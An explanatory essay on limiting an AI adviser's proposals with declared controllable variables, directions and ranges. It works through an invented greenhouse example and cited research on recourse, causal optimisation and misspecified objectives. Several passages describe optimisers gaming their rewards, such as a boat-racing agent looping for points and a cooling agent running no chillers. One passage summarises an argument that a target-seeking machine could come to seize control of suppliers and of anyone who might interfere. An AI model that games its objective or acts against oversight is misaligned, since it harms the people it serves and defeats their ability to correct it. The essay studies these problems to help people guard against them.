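# Limiting what an AI adviser may propose: declared variables, directions and ranges

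## What a declared action set is

An AI adviser recommends interventions, which are deliberate changes to something such as a greenhouse, a course of treatment, a public policy or one person's finances. It searches through possible changes, predicts what each would do, and proposes the one with the best predicted result. A person may then carry out the proposal, or a machine may do so without asking anyone. The people responsible usually have views about which changes are acceptable, and a simple way to impose those views is to write rules before the search begins. The rules state which variables the adviser may change, whether each may go up or down, and the largest change allowed. The declared action set is the set of all interventions that satisfy those rules.

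### Model, objective and search

An adviser needs a world model, which predicts how an intervention changes outcomes. The model can be a few equations an engineer wrote by hand or a large network trained on data. The adviser also needs an objective, which turns each predicted outcome into a score, such as kilograms of crop or the chance that a borrower repays. A search procedure then looks for the intervention with the highest score. The declared action set is the set of interventions that the procedure may consider.

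Many software tools have a predictive model but do not search for inputs themselves. *PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the what-if tools in 134 papers on visual analytics and human–computer interaction. In about half of the workflows (49.25%), a user changes an input and watches the prediction change. In 17.16%, labelled "goal seek", the user states an objective, optionally restricts the inputs, and the system searches for inputs that meet it. In one example, a loan applicant restricts the loan amount to between $25,000 and $40,000, and the software looks for the inputs within that range that make approval most likely. Only the goal-seeking tools are advisers in the sense used here. The difference matters because a user who picks each change by hand also screens it, whereas changes picked by software have to be screened some other way.

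The world model also has to predict the effect of *making* a change, which past records may not show. Suppose a grower's records link warm weeks to high yields. Some of those weeks were warm because the sun was out, and the sunlight also helped the plants grow. Turning up the heating adds warmth but no light, so it may raise yields less than the records suggest. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, a survey of optimisers that use causal models, warn that optimising on correlations alone can recommend actions that look promising in past data and then fail or do harm. They write the objective as E[Y | do(X = x)], the expected outcome Y when someone sets X to the value x. The "do" means that this setting replaces X's usual causes. Their notation limits X to manipulable variables and x to a feasible domain, so their problem statement already includes some version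 of a declared action set.

### A greenhouse example

Take an invented greenhouse adviser. It proposes a temperature change t, in degrees Celsius, and a change f in the strength of the liquid feed, in grams of fertiliser per litre. Its world model predicts the gain in weekly yield as

gain = 4t + 10f kilograms,

and its objective is that gain and nothing else. The grower has declared that temperature may only rise, by at most 3 °C, and that feed may change by anything from −1 to +0.5 g/L. Sensors record humidity, but the adviser may not set it. Some fertiliser also runs off into the drains, and runoff appears nowhere in the model.

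Both coefficients are positive, so the search ends at each variable's upper bound, t = 3 and f = 0.5, with a predicted gain of 12 + 5 = 17 kg. The worst permitted proposal, t = 0 and f = −1, has a predicted loss of 10 kg. Without the declaration, the formula has no best proposal, because every further degree adds another 4 kg to the predicted gain. A greenhouse 30 degrees hotter would have a predicted gain of 120 kg from temperature alone, which no grower believes.

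Real greenhouse controllers have the same layout but are more complex. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (Msaad, Harraway and McAllister, 2025) simulates 40 days of a lettuce crop in which a controller sets heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide injection every half hour. Heating must stay between 0 and 150 watts per square metre, and no input may change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step. These are hard limits, so the controller cannot choose a setting that breaks them.

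The researchers also want the air between 10 and 20 °C and the humidity no higher than 80%. Temperature and humidity depend on the weather and the crop as well as the controller, and Msaad and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty rules out strict enforcement. They instead use soft limits, which lower a proposal's score without excluding it. Each degree outside the temperature band adds a penalty of €0.005 per square metre at each step, which the value of extra lettuce can offset.

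The invented adviser treats temperature as something a grower can set directly and exactly. Msaad and colleagues instead treat heating power as the action and temperature as one of its results.

### The definition in symbols

Number the variables in the world model from 1 to n and write a proposal as a list of changes a = (a₁, …, aₙ), measured from present values. Let C be the set of controllable variables, the ones the adviser may propose setting directly. The proposal belongs to the declared action set A when it meets all of these conditions:

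- aᵢ = 0 for every variable i that is not in C;
- aᵢ ≥ 0 if variable i may only rise, and aᵢ ≤ 0 if it may only fall;
- lᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every variable i in C, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds.

If M is the world model and J the objective, the adviser looks for the a in A that maximizes J(M(a)). In the greenhouse, with the variables in the order temperature, feed, humidity, A contains every proposal (t, f, 0) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ f ≤ 0.5. The sign rule for temperature is redundant here because the lower bound is already 0. It is still useful to state it separately, because if someone later widens the range to ±5, the adviser still can't propose a colder greenhouse unless they also remove the sign rule.

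Anyone can check these conditions by reading the proposal, without predicting its effects, so they are all action limits. An outcome limit, such as "humidity must stay below 80%", requires a forecast to check in advance.

Several fields use similar definitions. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Rehearsal Learning via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, study how to find actions that avert a predicted bad outcome. They maximise the probability that the outcomes fall in a desired region, subject to a lower and an upper bound on each action. In their motivating example, a bank that predicts poor repayment can change its interest rate but not the market fluctuations that also affect repayment.

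Work on recourse often uses this definition. Recourse is advice to a person on what to change so that an automated decision, such as a loan refusal, comes out differently. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) define a set A(x) of feasible actions that depends on x, the person's present circumstances. For an immutable feature, the only action is 0, meaning no change. A person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one, so only applicants without a doctorate can change that feature. Their method then finds the easiest action in A(x) that flips the decision, or proves that none exists.

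That proof is only as reliable as the bounds. Bounds that are too tight make the tool wrongly report that an applicant can do nothing, while bounds that are too loose can let it count raising one's income from $50,000 to $1 million as a way out. Ustun and colleagues would err on the loose side for features such as income, because drastic changes show up as high costs in an audit. That seems right for an audit, where an analyst reads the costs, but riskier for an adviser whose proposals go straight to a machine.

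Someone has to declare which variables a person cannot change, because a filter that uses data to permit any change with a realistic-looking result can let through advice the person cannot follow. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. Students with much the same record but a different birthplace do get visas, so the filter would allow a change of birthplace unless someone had declared it fixed.

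### What the zeros leave open

A zero in the definition means that the adviser may not propose a change to that variable, but the variable can still change. Humidity has a zero, for example, and warming the greenhouse will still change it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) covers decision problems in which an agent can act on only some of the variables. The rest continue to respond to their causes, including interventions on other variables.

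Runoff is not one of the n variables, so it has no entry in the declaration, not even a zero, and the objective cannot penalize it. The cap on feed may limit runoff indirectly, but only if the grower considered runoff when setting the cap.

Published work has gaps of this kind too. In *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a learned controller cut cumulative violations of its humidity limits by 20.3% relative to a baseline controller. Growers care about excess humidity largely because it favours condensation and disease. The study does not model disease, so any benefit to plant health is an inference.

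### Two kinds of unintended intervention

An adviser can go wrong by making an out-of-bounds proposal, meaning an intervention that the people responsible did not mean to permit, such as raising the greenhouse temperature by 8 °C or switching on a humidifier. An out-of-bounds proposal may still be harmless, as a rise of 3.2 °C probably would be.

A harmful permitted proposal lies inside the declared action set but has effects that nobody wanted. The adviser's best proposal, t = 3 and f = 0.5, may well be an example: if the plants cannot take up the extra half gram per litre, the surplus leaves with the drain water. The grower's declaration also permits weaker feed, which would presumably reduce the runoff. But in the model, a cut of 1 g/L loses 10 kg with no offsetting gain, and the search does not account for harms that its objective omits.

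To test whether limits stop out-of-bounds proposals, one compares each proposal with the declaration and counts the violations. If the search cannot leave A, the count is zero by construction. Finding out whether a permitted proposal harms the drains or leaves requires measurements afterwards or a prediction beforehand, possibly from the same model that missed the harm in the first place. A trial that reports no violations is therefore good evidence about out-of-bounds proposals, but it provides close to no evidence about whether permitted proposals do harm.

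"Out of bounds" refers to what people meant to rule out, and the declaration is their attempt to write that down, so it can contain mistakes. Suppose the grower types 5 as the upper bound for feed when she meant 0.5. The search moves to f = 5, the predicted gain rises to 12 + 50 = 62 kg, and every automatic check passes because the proposal is within the written set. Only someone who looks at the number will catch the mistake.

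### A current adviser: COAST

Besides plant control and recourse, problems of this form come up in timing traffic signals, where a minimum green phase for pedestrians is an ordinary lower bound, and in choosing drug targets. *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* (Song, Mueller and Manatakis, 2026) describes a recent example from drug research, COAST, developed at the pharmaceutical company Merck. COAST starts from measurements of a system in two states, such as diseased and healthy cells. It learns a causal graph of the genes involved, fits a model to each state, and searches for shifts in gene activity that would move the first state towards the second. The objective penalises the remaining distance to the target state, the disturbance the same shifts would cause in cells already in that state, and the total size of the shifts. The penalty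 on size is a soft limit that favours proposals affecting few genes.

COAST also has three hard limits. One sets the shift to zero for every gene outside a permitted list, which is the first condition of the definition above. Another keeps each gene's level after the intervention within a stated range, to rule out impossibilities such as negative expression. The last caps the ratio of each gene's average level after the intervention to its level before. The range and ratio limits apply to the model's predictions, so they are outcome limits and hold in a real cell only as far as the model is right. Song and colleagues call this dependence on the learned causal models a key limitation.

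The permitted list comes partly from the scientist and partly from the software, because COAST picks from the genes that its own analysis ranks as most influential. In a run on mouse brain cells, statistical selection reduced 1,046 genes to 263, and the ranking then reduced those to 38. A zero in the answer can therefore mean that the software never shortlisted the gene or that a scientist ruled it out, and only the scientist's exclusion is a declaration.

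In tests on melanoma cells with a single gene knocked out, COAST identified the right gene in all three cases. Its models estimated that changing that gene alone explained 75%, 57% and 28% of the difference between the two states. Proposals that changed more genes scored higher. For the CTSD knockout, the score rose to 82% when COAST lowered CTSD and also raised the genes DNMT1 and NPC2. Song and colleagues suggest that such gains may reflect off-target effects in the original experiments and the averaging of noise.

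A laboratory that can only switch genes off could not carry out those two increases. None of the three hard limits restricts direction, so such a laboratory would have to add one that does. The tests are decent evidence that COAST finds the right genes, but Song and colleagues report no run without the limits, so it is unclear how many unwanted proposals the limits prevented.

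## Why an optimiser proposes interventions nobody wanted

The greenhouse adviser proposes the strongest feed its declaration permits because extra yield raises its score and runoff does not lower it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He says in the same piece that his main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions (the passage is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*). Because quality here means the expected score under the machine's objective, a better search can make the outcome worse.

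The remark compresses an argument with several premises:

1. The objective covers only some of the things people value.
2. The adviser can raise its score by sacrificing something the objective omits, because both depend on the same resources or the same actions.
3. More always scores higher, so the search has no natural stopping point.
4. The search is good enough to find these trades, and no limit puts them out of reach.

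If all of this holds, the search keeps giving up more of the omitted thing until it reaches a limit. Whether people end up worse off depends on how much they valued what they lost.

The argument depends on a trade-off that Russell's sentence leaves implicit. The colour of the greenhouse door has no effect on yield, so every colour scores the same and nothing pushes the search towards an extreme one. Feed strength involves a trade-off because it affects both yield and runoff.

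### The cost of the runoff

Suppose that each extra gram of fertiliser per litre does runoff damage that the grower would give up 15 kg of yield to avoid. The true value of a proposal is then

4t + 10f − 15f = 4t − 5f,

while the adviser still scores it as 4t + 10f. For the feed alone, the two compare like this:

| Change in feed (g/L) | Score (kg) | True value (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | +5 |
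| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +5 | −2.5 |
| +10 | +100 | −50 |

The two columns rank the options in opposite orders. Without a limit, the search ranks +10 above +0.5 and would rank +100 above both. The grower's cap of 0.5 limits the loss to 2.5 kg. The adviser's full proposal, t = 3 and f = 0.5, is actually worth 12 − 2.5 = 9.5 kg instead of the predicted 17, so the grower still does better than if she did nothing. But her declaration also permits t = 3 with f = −1, which is worth 17 kg. The adviser does not propose this option because it predicts a gain of only 2 kg.

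The cap limits the damage but does not correct the objective. For any positive cap c, the search proposes c and the grower loses 5c. If she permits only reductions in feed, the search proposes no change, because every cut lowers the score. That prevents the loss, but she misses the 5 kg she would have gained from weaker feed.

She can, however, set a cap without knowing the figure of 15, or even that runoff is the problem, as long as she thinks large increases in feed are a bad idea. Lanier (2014) argues in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay Russell was responding to, that policy should deal with the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm behind it is a distraction. A cap on feed limits the actuator. Russell's argument about the algorithm explains why the search will usually go right up to that limit.

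### A general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. Their world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i also cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that covers only J of the attributes, with J < L. The machine then changes the world step by step so that the proxy score approaches its upper limit, or grows for ever if it has none. In the greenhouse, the attributes would be yield and clean drain water, and the proxy would cover only yield.

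If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it a little further, spend the freed resources on a covered attribute, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad outcome, because a floor can be perfectly comfortable.

Their main theorem shows that, for any level u of true value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that covers only some of the attributes and always rises with the ones it covers, provided that the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worth less than u.

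The proof extends the same swap. Among the possible states worth at least u, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. Taking a small amount from an omitted attribute in that state and giving the freed resources to a covered one produces a state with a higher proxy score, which is possible as long as the floor is low enough. But the starting state already had the best score of any state worth at least u, so the new one must be worth less than u. A machine that keeps raising the score therefore has to leave the set of states worth at least u. The converse also holds. If that set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a machine can optimise fully while true value keeps returning to at least u.

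The straight-line greenhouse formula fails the compactness condition. Under it, an adviser scored only on clean drains would keep cutting the feed indefinitely, and true value would rise by 5 kg for every gram removed. The theorem covers all incomplete objectives, so this one harmless exception means its conclusion fails here. An adviser scored only on yield would still do unlimited damage if nothing capped the feed.

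Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, because those are easier to measure. As the system optimises, true value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The best possible split is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each of those two and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The floor at zero limits the loss, and the theorem's "however low" applies only if attributes can fall much further.

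### Two remedies

One remedy in the same paper is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The proxy can then be the person's true utility with those attributes held fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the greenhouse, this would rule out any change in feed, since feed alters runoff. The adviser would propose only t = 3, which would deliver the full 12 kg.

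Freezing an attribute is much more demanding than giving it a zero in a declared action set, because a frozen attribute must not move even as a side effect of a permitted change. Freezing therefore limits outcomes, and it would also have to cover things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this problem to remain hard to solve robustly.

Their other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. Revision alone does not guarantee a gain, because a machine could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review. The best the person can guarantee against such a machine is to gain nothing, by switching it off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to free resources for a covered one. The person must also put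 into the proxy the J attributes that currently give the most true value per unit of resource. Small moves that raise the proxy score then raise true value too. After larger moves the ranking may change, and the person has to choose again. The guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews and does not interfere with them.

An allowed range measured from present values can provide some of that slowness. If the adviser may raise feed by at most 0.5 g/L and the grower tests her drain water before the next proposal, she can add runoff to the objective after losing 2.5 kg. If she instead approves another 0.5 g/L every week without testing, after twenty weeks feed will be 10 g/L higher and she will be losing 50 kg a week in true value, while the adviser reports a gain of 100 kg.

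In the model, combining both remedies leads the process to the best possible state for the person. The proof needs the assumptions behind both remedies, and according to the paper, each set is hard to meet in practice.

### A cooling plant with no chillers

A simulator built largely at DeepMind has an unwanted optimum of this kind, which the researchers worked out in advance. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a plant that chills water to cool a building. They use it to train reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which settings earn the most reward. The basic reward is

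r = 1 / (W/α + 1),

where W is the power the plant consumes and α is a scaling constant. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the plant uses no power. The temperature of the building does not appear in it.

In the simplest task, an agent controls only the number of chillers, the refrigeration units that use the most power, with no other restrictions. The optimal policy is to run none. When the choice was 0 or 1, all three learning algorithms tested learned this in about 100 training steps. In another task, the agent sets the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and the optimum is the highest setting available.

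When a hard limit permits only one or two chillers, the optimal policy is to run one. That is better for the people in the building, but it is still the lowest number permitted. A further task also requires the chilled-water supply to stay within a temperature range, and the optimal policy then runs one or two chillers, depending on the weather. This requirement is an outcome limit that covers something the reward omitted. It also made the task harder, and only one of the three algorithms learned the optimal policy.

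Unlike the greenhouse declaration, the simulator's hard limits still let an agent choose a forbidden number of chillers. Doing so ends the training episode, so the agent has to learn to avoid that choice.

Chervonyi and colleagues made the zero-chiller task trivial as a warm-up for harder ones. It is good evidence that a reward based only on power use has an absurd optimum and that ordinary algorithms find it quickly, but not of how often engineers leave something important out of a real objective. The trials on live cooling plants, covered in a later section, are a better guide to practice.

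### When the search stops short

Real objectives do not always reward ever-larger changes. Suppose overfeeding eventually harms the plants, so the adviser scores a change in feed as 10f − 5f² instead of 10f. The score peaks at f = 1, so the search stops there even without a cap. The proposal is now moderate instead of extreme, but it is still bad. It scores +5, but 15 kg of runoff damage brings its true value down to −10.

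Diminishing returns do not stop the search if they shrink but never reach zero, because the optimiser still pursues tiny gains. They can also help to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition holds when, among other things, the true value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Early trades may then be worth making, but later ones stop being worthwhile even though the proxy still rises.

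A cost inside the objective can do better if it is large enough. If the grower subtracts a fertiliser price equivalent to 12 kg per g/L, each extra gram scores −2, and the search picks the weakest feed she permits. That feed is also best for the drains, although runoff did not affect the choice. At 9 kg per g/L, each extra gram scores +1, and the search returns to the cap.

Poor search can also keep an adviser away from the extremes. In the chiller-temperature task, two of the three algorithms ended up at the highest setting, but the third settled on a suboptimal, lower setting in all three of its runs. This protection is unreliable because a software upgrade would remove it.

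Another option is to give the adviser an ordinary target instead of something to maximise. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a factory machine that should make 15 widgets. It has much less reason to do anything drastic than a machine that should make as many as possible. But suppose that its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then

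−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²,

so the machine can gain by making output less variable as well as by getting the average right. The post argues that driving the variance to an unusually low level could require excess capacity, control of suppliers and, in the end, control of anyone who might interfere.

That last step assumes a machine with many options, and a declared action set would remove most of them. A smaller version of the problem remains within the set. If the greenhouse adviser must hit a gain of exactly 15 kg, then t = 3 with f = 0.3 and t = 2.5 with f = 0.5 score equally well, although their true values are 10.5 and 7.5. If stronger feed also made yields steadier from week to week, the adviser would favour the second option, which is the worse one.

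### Whether anyone can write a complete objective

If the grower adds runoff to the objective, weighted by the harm it actually does, the adviser scores proposals as 4t − 5f. It proposes t = 3 and f = −1, as she would herself, and the cap on feed no longer prevents any runoff. In principle, then, a complete objective needs no cap. In this example the grower should still keep her ranges, because the straight-line formula predicts a gain of another 5 kg for each gram of fertiliser removed, even after there is none left to remove. That is an error in the world model, as is any failure to predict a harm. A later section covers such errors.

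Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reply that in practice nobody can write a complete objective. An optimiser needs an explicit mathematical function, but people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases unstated. Even one person's preferences are rarely consistent. Training a second model to predict what people want does not avoid the problem, because that model will also make errors.

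The paper connects these gaps to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a well-known example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards instead of finishing the race.

How bad this gets depends on the gap between the score and the true value. A candidate can score very highly because it is very good or because the score is very wrong. If extreme goodness is more common than extreme error, picking the highest scorers still works, which researchers call benign Goodhart. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the top scores come to reflect mostly error. In weak Goodhart, the link between score and true value disappears among the highest scorers. In strong Goodhart, it turns negative, and further optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody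 can write down the true goal, nobody can tell beforehand which case applies or at what point optimisation stops working. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting model size.

The claim about completeness seems right, and it applies to narrow advisers too. The grower can add runoff once she knows about it, but she can't check that nothing else is missing. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares the problem to a contract, whose parties cannot foresee every contingency. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell also says objectives are hard to specify completely and correctly, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective.

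The further claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default is less well supported. Not knowing how large the errors get is no evidence that they get very large. Maier and colleagues argue for the claim on the grounds that a general-purpose system's objective leaves many things unconstrained, so the error has many ways to grow. This argument is weaker for an adviser with two controllable variables. The mathematical results behind it also cover only particular families of probability distributions and describe what happens as selection becomes ever stronger.

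A declared action set is written in advance, so it will have omissions, just as the objective does. But if the grower forgets to list a variable as controllable, the adviser is not allowed to set it, whereas the search can freely sacrifice anything she leaves out of the objective. Omissions from the declaration are therefore safer, except where a permitted change harms something indirectly, as feed does through runoff.

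How well a cap protects against those indirect harms depends on how much damage each unit does. If a gram of feed does h kilograms' worth of runoff damage, a cap of 0.5 limits the loss from feed to 0.5 × (h − 10). With h = 15, that is 2.5 kg. If the drains run into a trout stream and h is 1,500, the same cap allows a loss of 745 kg. To choose a sensible cap, the grower needs to know that the drains reach a trout stream, but not the exact value of h.

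## Which variables count as controllable

The grower had to know where her drains lead before she could choose a sensible cap on feed. Deciding which variables an adviser may change at all takes the same kind of knowledge, because changing one variable usually changes others.

### Three classes of variable

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, sort the variables that describe a loan applicant into three classes:

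- An actionable variable is one the applicant can change directly, such as a bank balance.
- A mutable but non-actionable variable can change, but only in response to something else. Nobody can set their own credit score, for example, but it may respond to salary or savings.
- An immutable variable, such as race or birthplace, must not change at all.

Actionable variables are the controllable variables of a declared action set. The declaration assigns zero to variables of the other two classes, so it treats a credit score, which can change when other variables change, the same as a birthplace, which cannot change. These two classes need different rules in most real systems, because variables affect one another. The same rule would work for both if no variable affected any other, since a variable could then change only if someone changed it directly.

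Whether a variable is actionable can also depend on the values of other variables. In examples from the same paper, a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, and a patient can have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure. A fixed list of controllable variables may therefore be wrong for some people. Karimi and colleagues stress that a causal model does not determine which variables someone can act on, so people have to decide that from what the variables mean.

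### Setting a variable and observing it

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In the greenhouse, arrows run from temperature and feed to yield, and from temperature to humidity. A variable's causes are all the variables connected to it by a chain of arrows, of any length, that leads to it. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some unexplained variation.

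To predict what happens when someone sets a variable, one deletes the arrows that point into it, fixes its value and recomputes everything downstream. Observing the variable leaves all the arrows in place. The two calculations can give results of different sizes, as in the earlier example of warm, sunny weeks, or even lead to opposite choices, as in an example from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*.

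Doctors at a clinic give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of all patients, while treatment 1 would cure only the youngest 30%. (The example doesn't specify the size of this gap, and 10 points is a convenient choice.) In the clinic's records, nobody who received treatment 0 recovered, because they were all too old. Of every 80 patients who received treatment 1, 30 recovered, or 37.5%. An adviser that relies on these records picks treatment 1. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Age affects both the prescription and recovery, and setting the treatment removes the arrow from age to prescription in the causal diagram.

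### A variable off the list can still move

Suppose humidity in the greenhouse falls by 2 percentage points for each degree of warming. The permitted rise of 3 °C then lowers it by 6 points, say from 70% to 64%. An automatic check passes the proposal because its humidity entry is zero.

The zero is correct if the grower left humidity off the list because she doesn't own a humidifier, but it gives her no protection if she left it off because her seedlings suffer in dry air. She might want the zero to mean "keep humidity at 70%", but holding a variable still is an intervention too, because someone would have to run a humidifier to put back the 6 points.

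Many recourse tools compute which features would have to differ for the applicant to be approved, and mistakenly present those differences as advice. Karimi and colleagues show that, in general, following such advice produces the predicted profile only if the changed features affect no others. Otherwise the applicant must also keep the affected features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible. In 2020, they surveyed more than 50 papers on recourse and found that the vast majority produced such explanations instead of modelling the effects of the applicant's actions.

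The side effects of changing a variable can cancel the benefit. In one example in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a team moves a rice paddy uphill to raise its yield, but every 100 metres of altitude cools the paddy by about 1 °C, so the yield may not improve.

Side effects can also help. Suppose an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, and her total is $200,000. If the two features were independent, she would need $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But she saves 30% of her salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her balance, which closes the gap (10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000). By the paper's measure of effort, getting the raise takes about half as much as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

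Karimi and colleagues found similar reductions in effort on a real credit dataset, using a causal model they fitted. For one 32-year-old applicant, the method that ignored causal links recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. The better advice relied on this change even though the repayment period was not on the list. Requiring every unlisted variable to stay fixed would therefore be a bad default.

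### Protecting a variable's causes

For immutable variables, which must not change, Karimi and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the adviser may not intervene on the variable or on any of its causes. In the notation of the declared action set, protecting variable i requires aⱼ = 0 for i itself and for every variable j with a chain of arrows leading to i.

The paper's example is that making race immutable makes birthplace immutable too. The choice is awkward because few people would draw an arrow from birthplace to race, and nobody can change either. The greenhouse is a clearer case. To protect humidity, the grower must take temperature off the list of controllable variables. If the graph is correct, no permitted proposal can then change humidity, although the weather still can.

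This has the same effect as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of freezing an attribute, but it is an action limit, because whoever drew the graph has already done the forecasting. If the grower forgets the arrow from temperature to humidity, the rule lets the adviser turn up the heating. The rule cannot protect runoff, because runoff is not in the graph.

With temperature removed from the controllable variables, the adviser can change only feed. It proposes the strongest feed permitted, which is worth −2.5 kg after counting the harm from runoff. Its earlier proposal was worth 9.5 kg before counting any harm from dry air. Unless the dry air would have done more than 12 kg of harm, protecting humidity has left the grower worse off, and she would do better to switch the adviser off.

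Wrongly labeling a variable "immutable" rules out more actions when the variable has more causes. If someone labels credit score "immutable" instead of "mutable but non-actionable", the rule bars changes to salary and savings because they affect the score, and the applicant may have nothing left to try.

The rule can also bar harmless interventions. Suppose that warming dries the air only because automatic vents open when it gets hot. The grower could set the vents by hand and then raise the temperature without affecting humidity. The rule would still forbid this because temperature is a cause of humidity in the original graph. The rule also treats a 0.1-point drop in humidity the same as a 6-point drop. An outcome limit on humidity would distinguish between them. The section after next compares outcome limits with action limits.

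### Setting a variable or adding to it

Controllable variables also respond to their causes, so a declaration should specify what changing one means. A hard intervention replaces the value that the variable's causes would have produced, while an additive intervention adds to that value.

Suppose the loan applicant gets her $10,000 raise and a relative also gives her $2,000. Under an additive reading, her balance rises by $3,000 from savings and $2,000 from the gift, to $30,000. The lender's total is 85,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 235,000, and she gets the loan. Under a hard reading, the adviser fixes her balance at $27,000, which leaves out the $3,000 in savings. The total is 220,000, and the lender refuses her.

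Karimi and colleagues suggest deciding whether each variable's intervention is hard or additive before the search begins. Extra insulin can only be additive, because an injection does not turn off the body's own regulation. An amputation can only be hard. Controlling the temperature in a greenhouse is a hard intervention, because it cancels the effect of altitude or weather. The choice also affects what an allowed range limits. If the declaration caps changes to the balance at $2,000 and the intervention is additive, the cap limits only the amount added. A gift can then stay within the cap while the balance rises by $5,000, because other causes also raise the balance.

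### Causal Bayesian optimisation

An adviser also has to choose which of its controllable variables to set. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial is slow or expensive. It repeatedly fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses the model to pick a promising next trial. The standard version sets every input in every trial. Aglietti, Lu and colleagues (2020) introduced causal Bayesian optimisation, which can leave some inputs alone.

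The optimiser works with an outcome, manipulable variables that each have a range of possible settings, and non-manipulable variables that it can only observe. It looks for the best subset of the manipulable variables to set and the best values for that subset. With m manipulable variables, it has 2ᵐ subsets to choose from, including the empty one, which means doing nothing.

The causal graph reduces the number of subsets to consider. If a variable has no effect on the outcome once others in the subset are fixed, there is no need to set it. In one example graph, 200 inputs affect the outcome through only two of them, so setting those two gives the same expected outcome as setting all 200. The optimiser first uses past records to estimate the effects of setting each remaining subset. It then runs the trial with the largest expected improvement per unit of cost. In some rounds it only observes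 the system, which improves the estimates.

Setting every manipulable variable can do worse than setting only some. In a simulated test with three manipulable variables, B, D and E, the best intervention set B and D and left E alone. Aglietti and colleagues explain that setting B can push the variables downstream of it outside their own ranges, producing outcomes the optimiser could not get by setting everything directly.

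They count this as an advantage of the method, but it is a loophole for someone who chose the ranges as a safeguard. Suppose the grower buys equipment to control humidity and lets the adviser change humidity by up to 4 points either way. The adviser could instead leave humidity unset and raise the temperature by 3 °C. The air would then become 6 points drier, and every entry in the proposal would still obey the declaration. An adviser whose model linked dry air to higher yields would have a reason to leave humidity unset.

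How much causal information helps depends on whether it is correct. In a 2026 benchmark, Huang and colleagues compared seven causal methods with an ordinary Bayesian optimiser on thirteen datasets. No method was consistently best, and the ordinary optimiser stayed competitive in several settings. Supplying a wrong causal graph or omitting a variable changed the rankings substantially.

### How removing one variable changes the value of others

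In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly picks an action, sees a reward, and tries to lose as little reward as possible while learning which action is best. In a structural causal bandit, the actions are interventions on variables in a causal graph. The adviser knows the graph but not the equations that relate its variables, and it uses the graph to shortlist interventions before trying any.

In one ten-variable simulation in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, even partial knowledge of the graph cut the number of possible actions from 19,683 to 54. With this shortlist, one standard learning method's total reward over 50,000 rounds was 31 lower than if it had always taken the best action, compared with about 4,930 lower without the shortlist.

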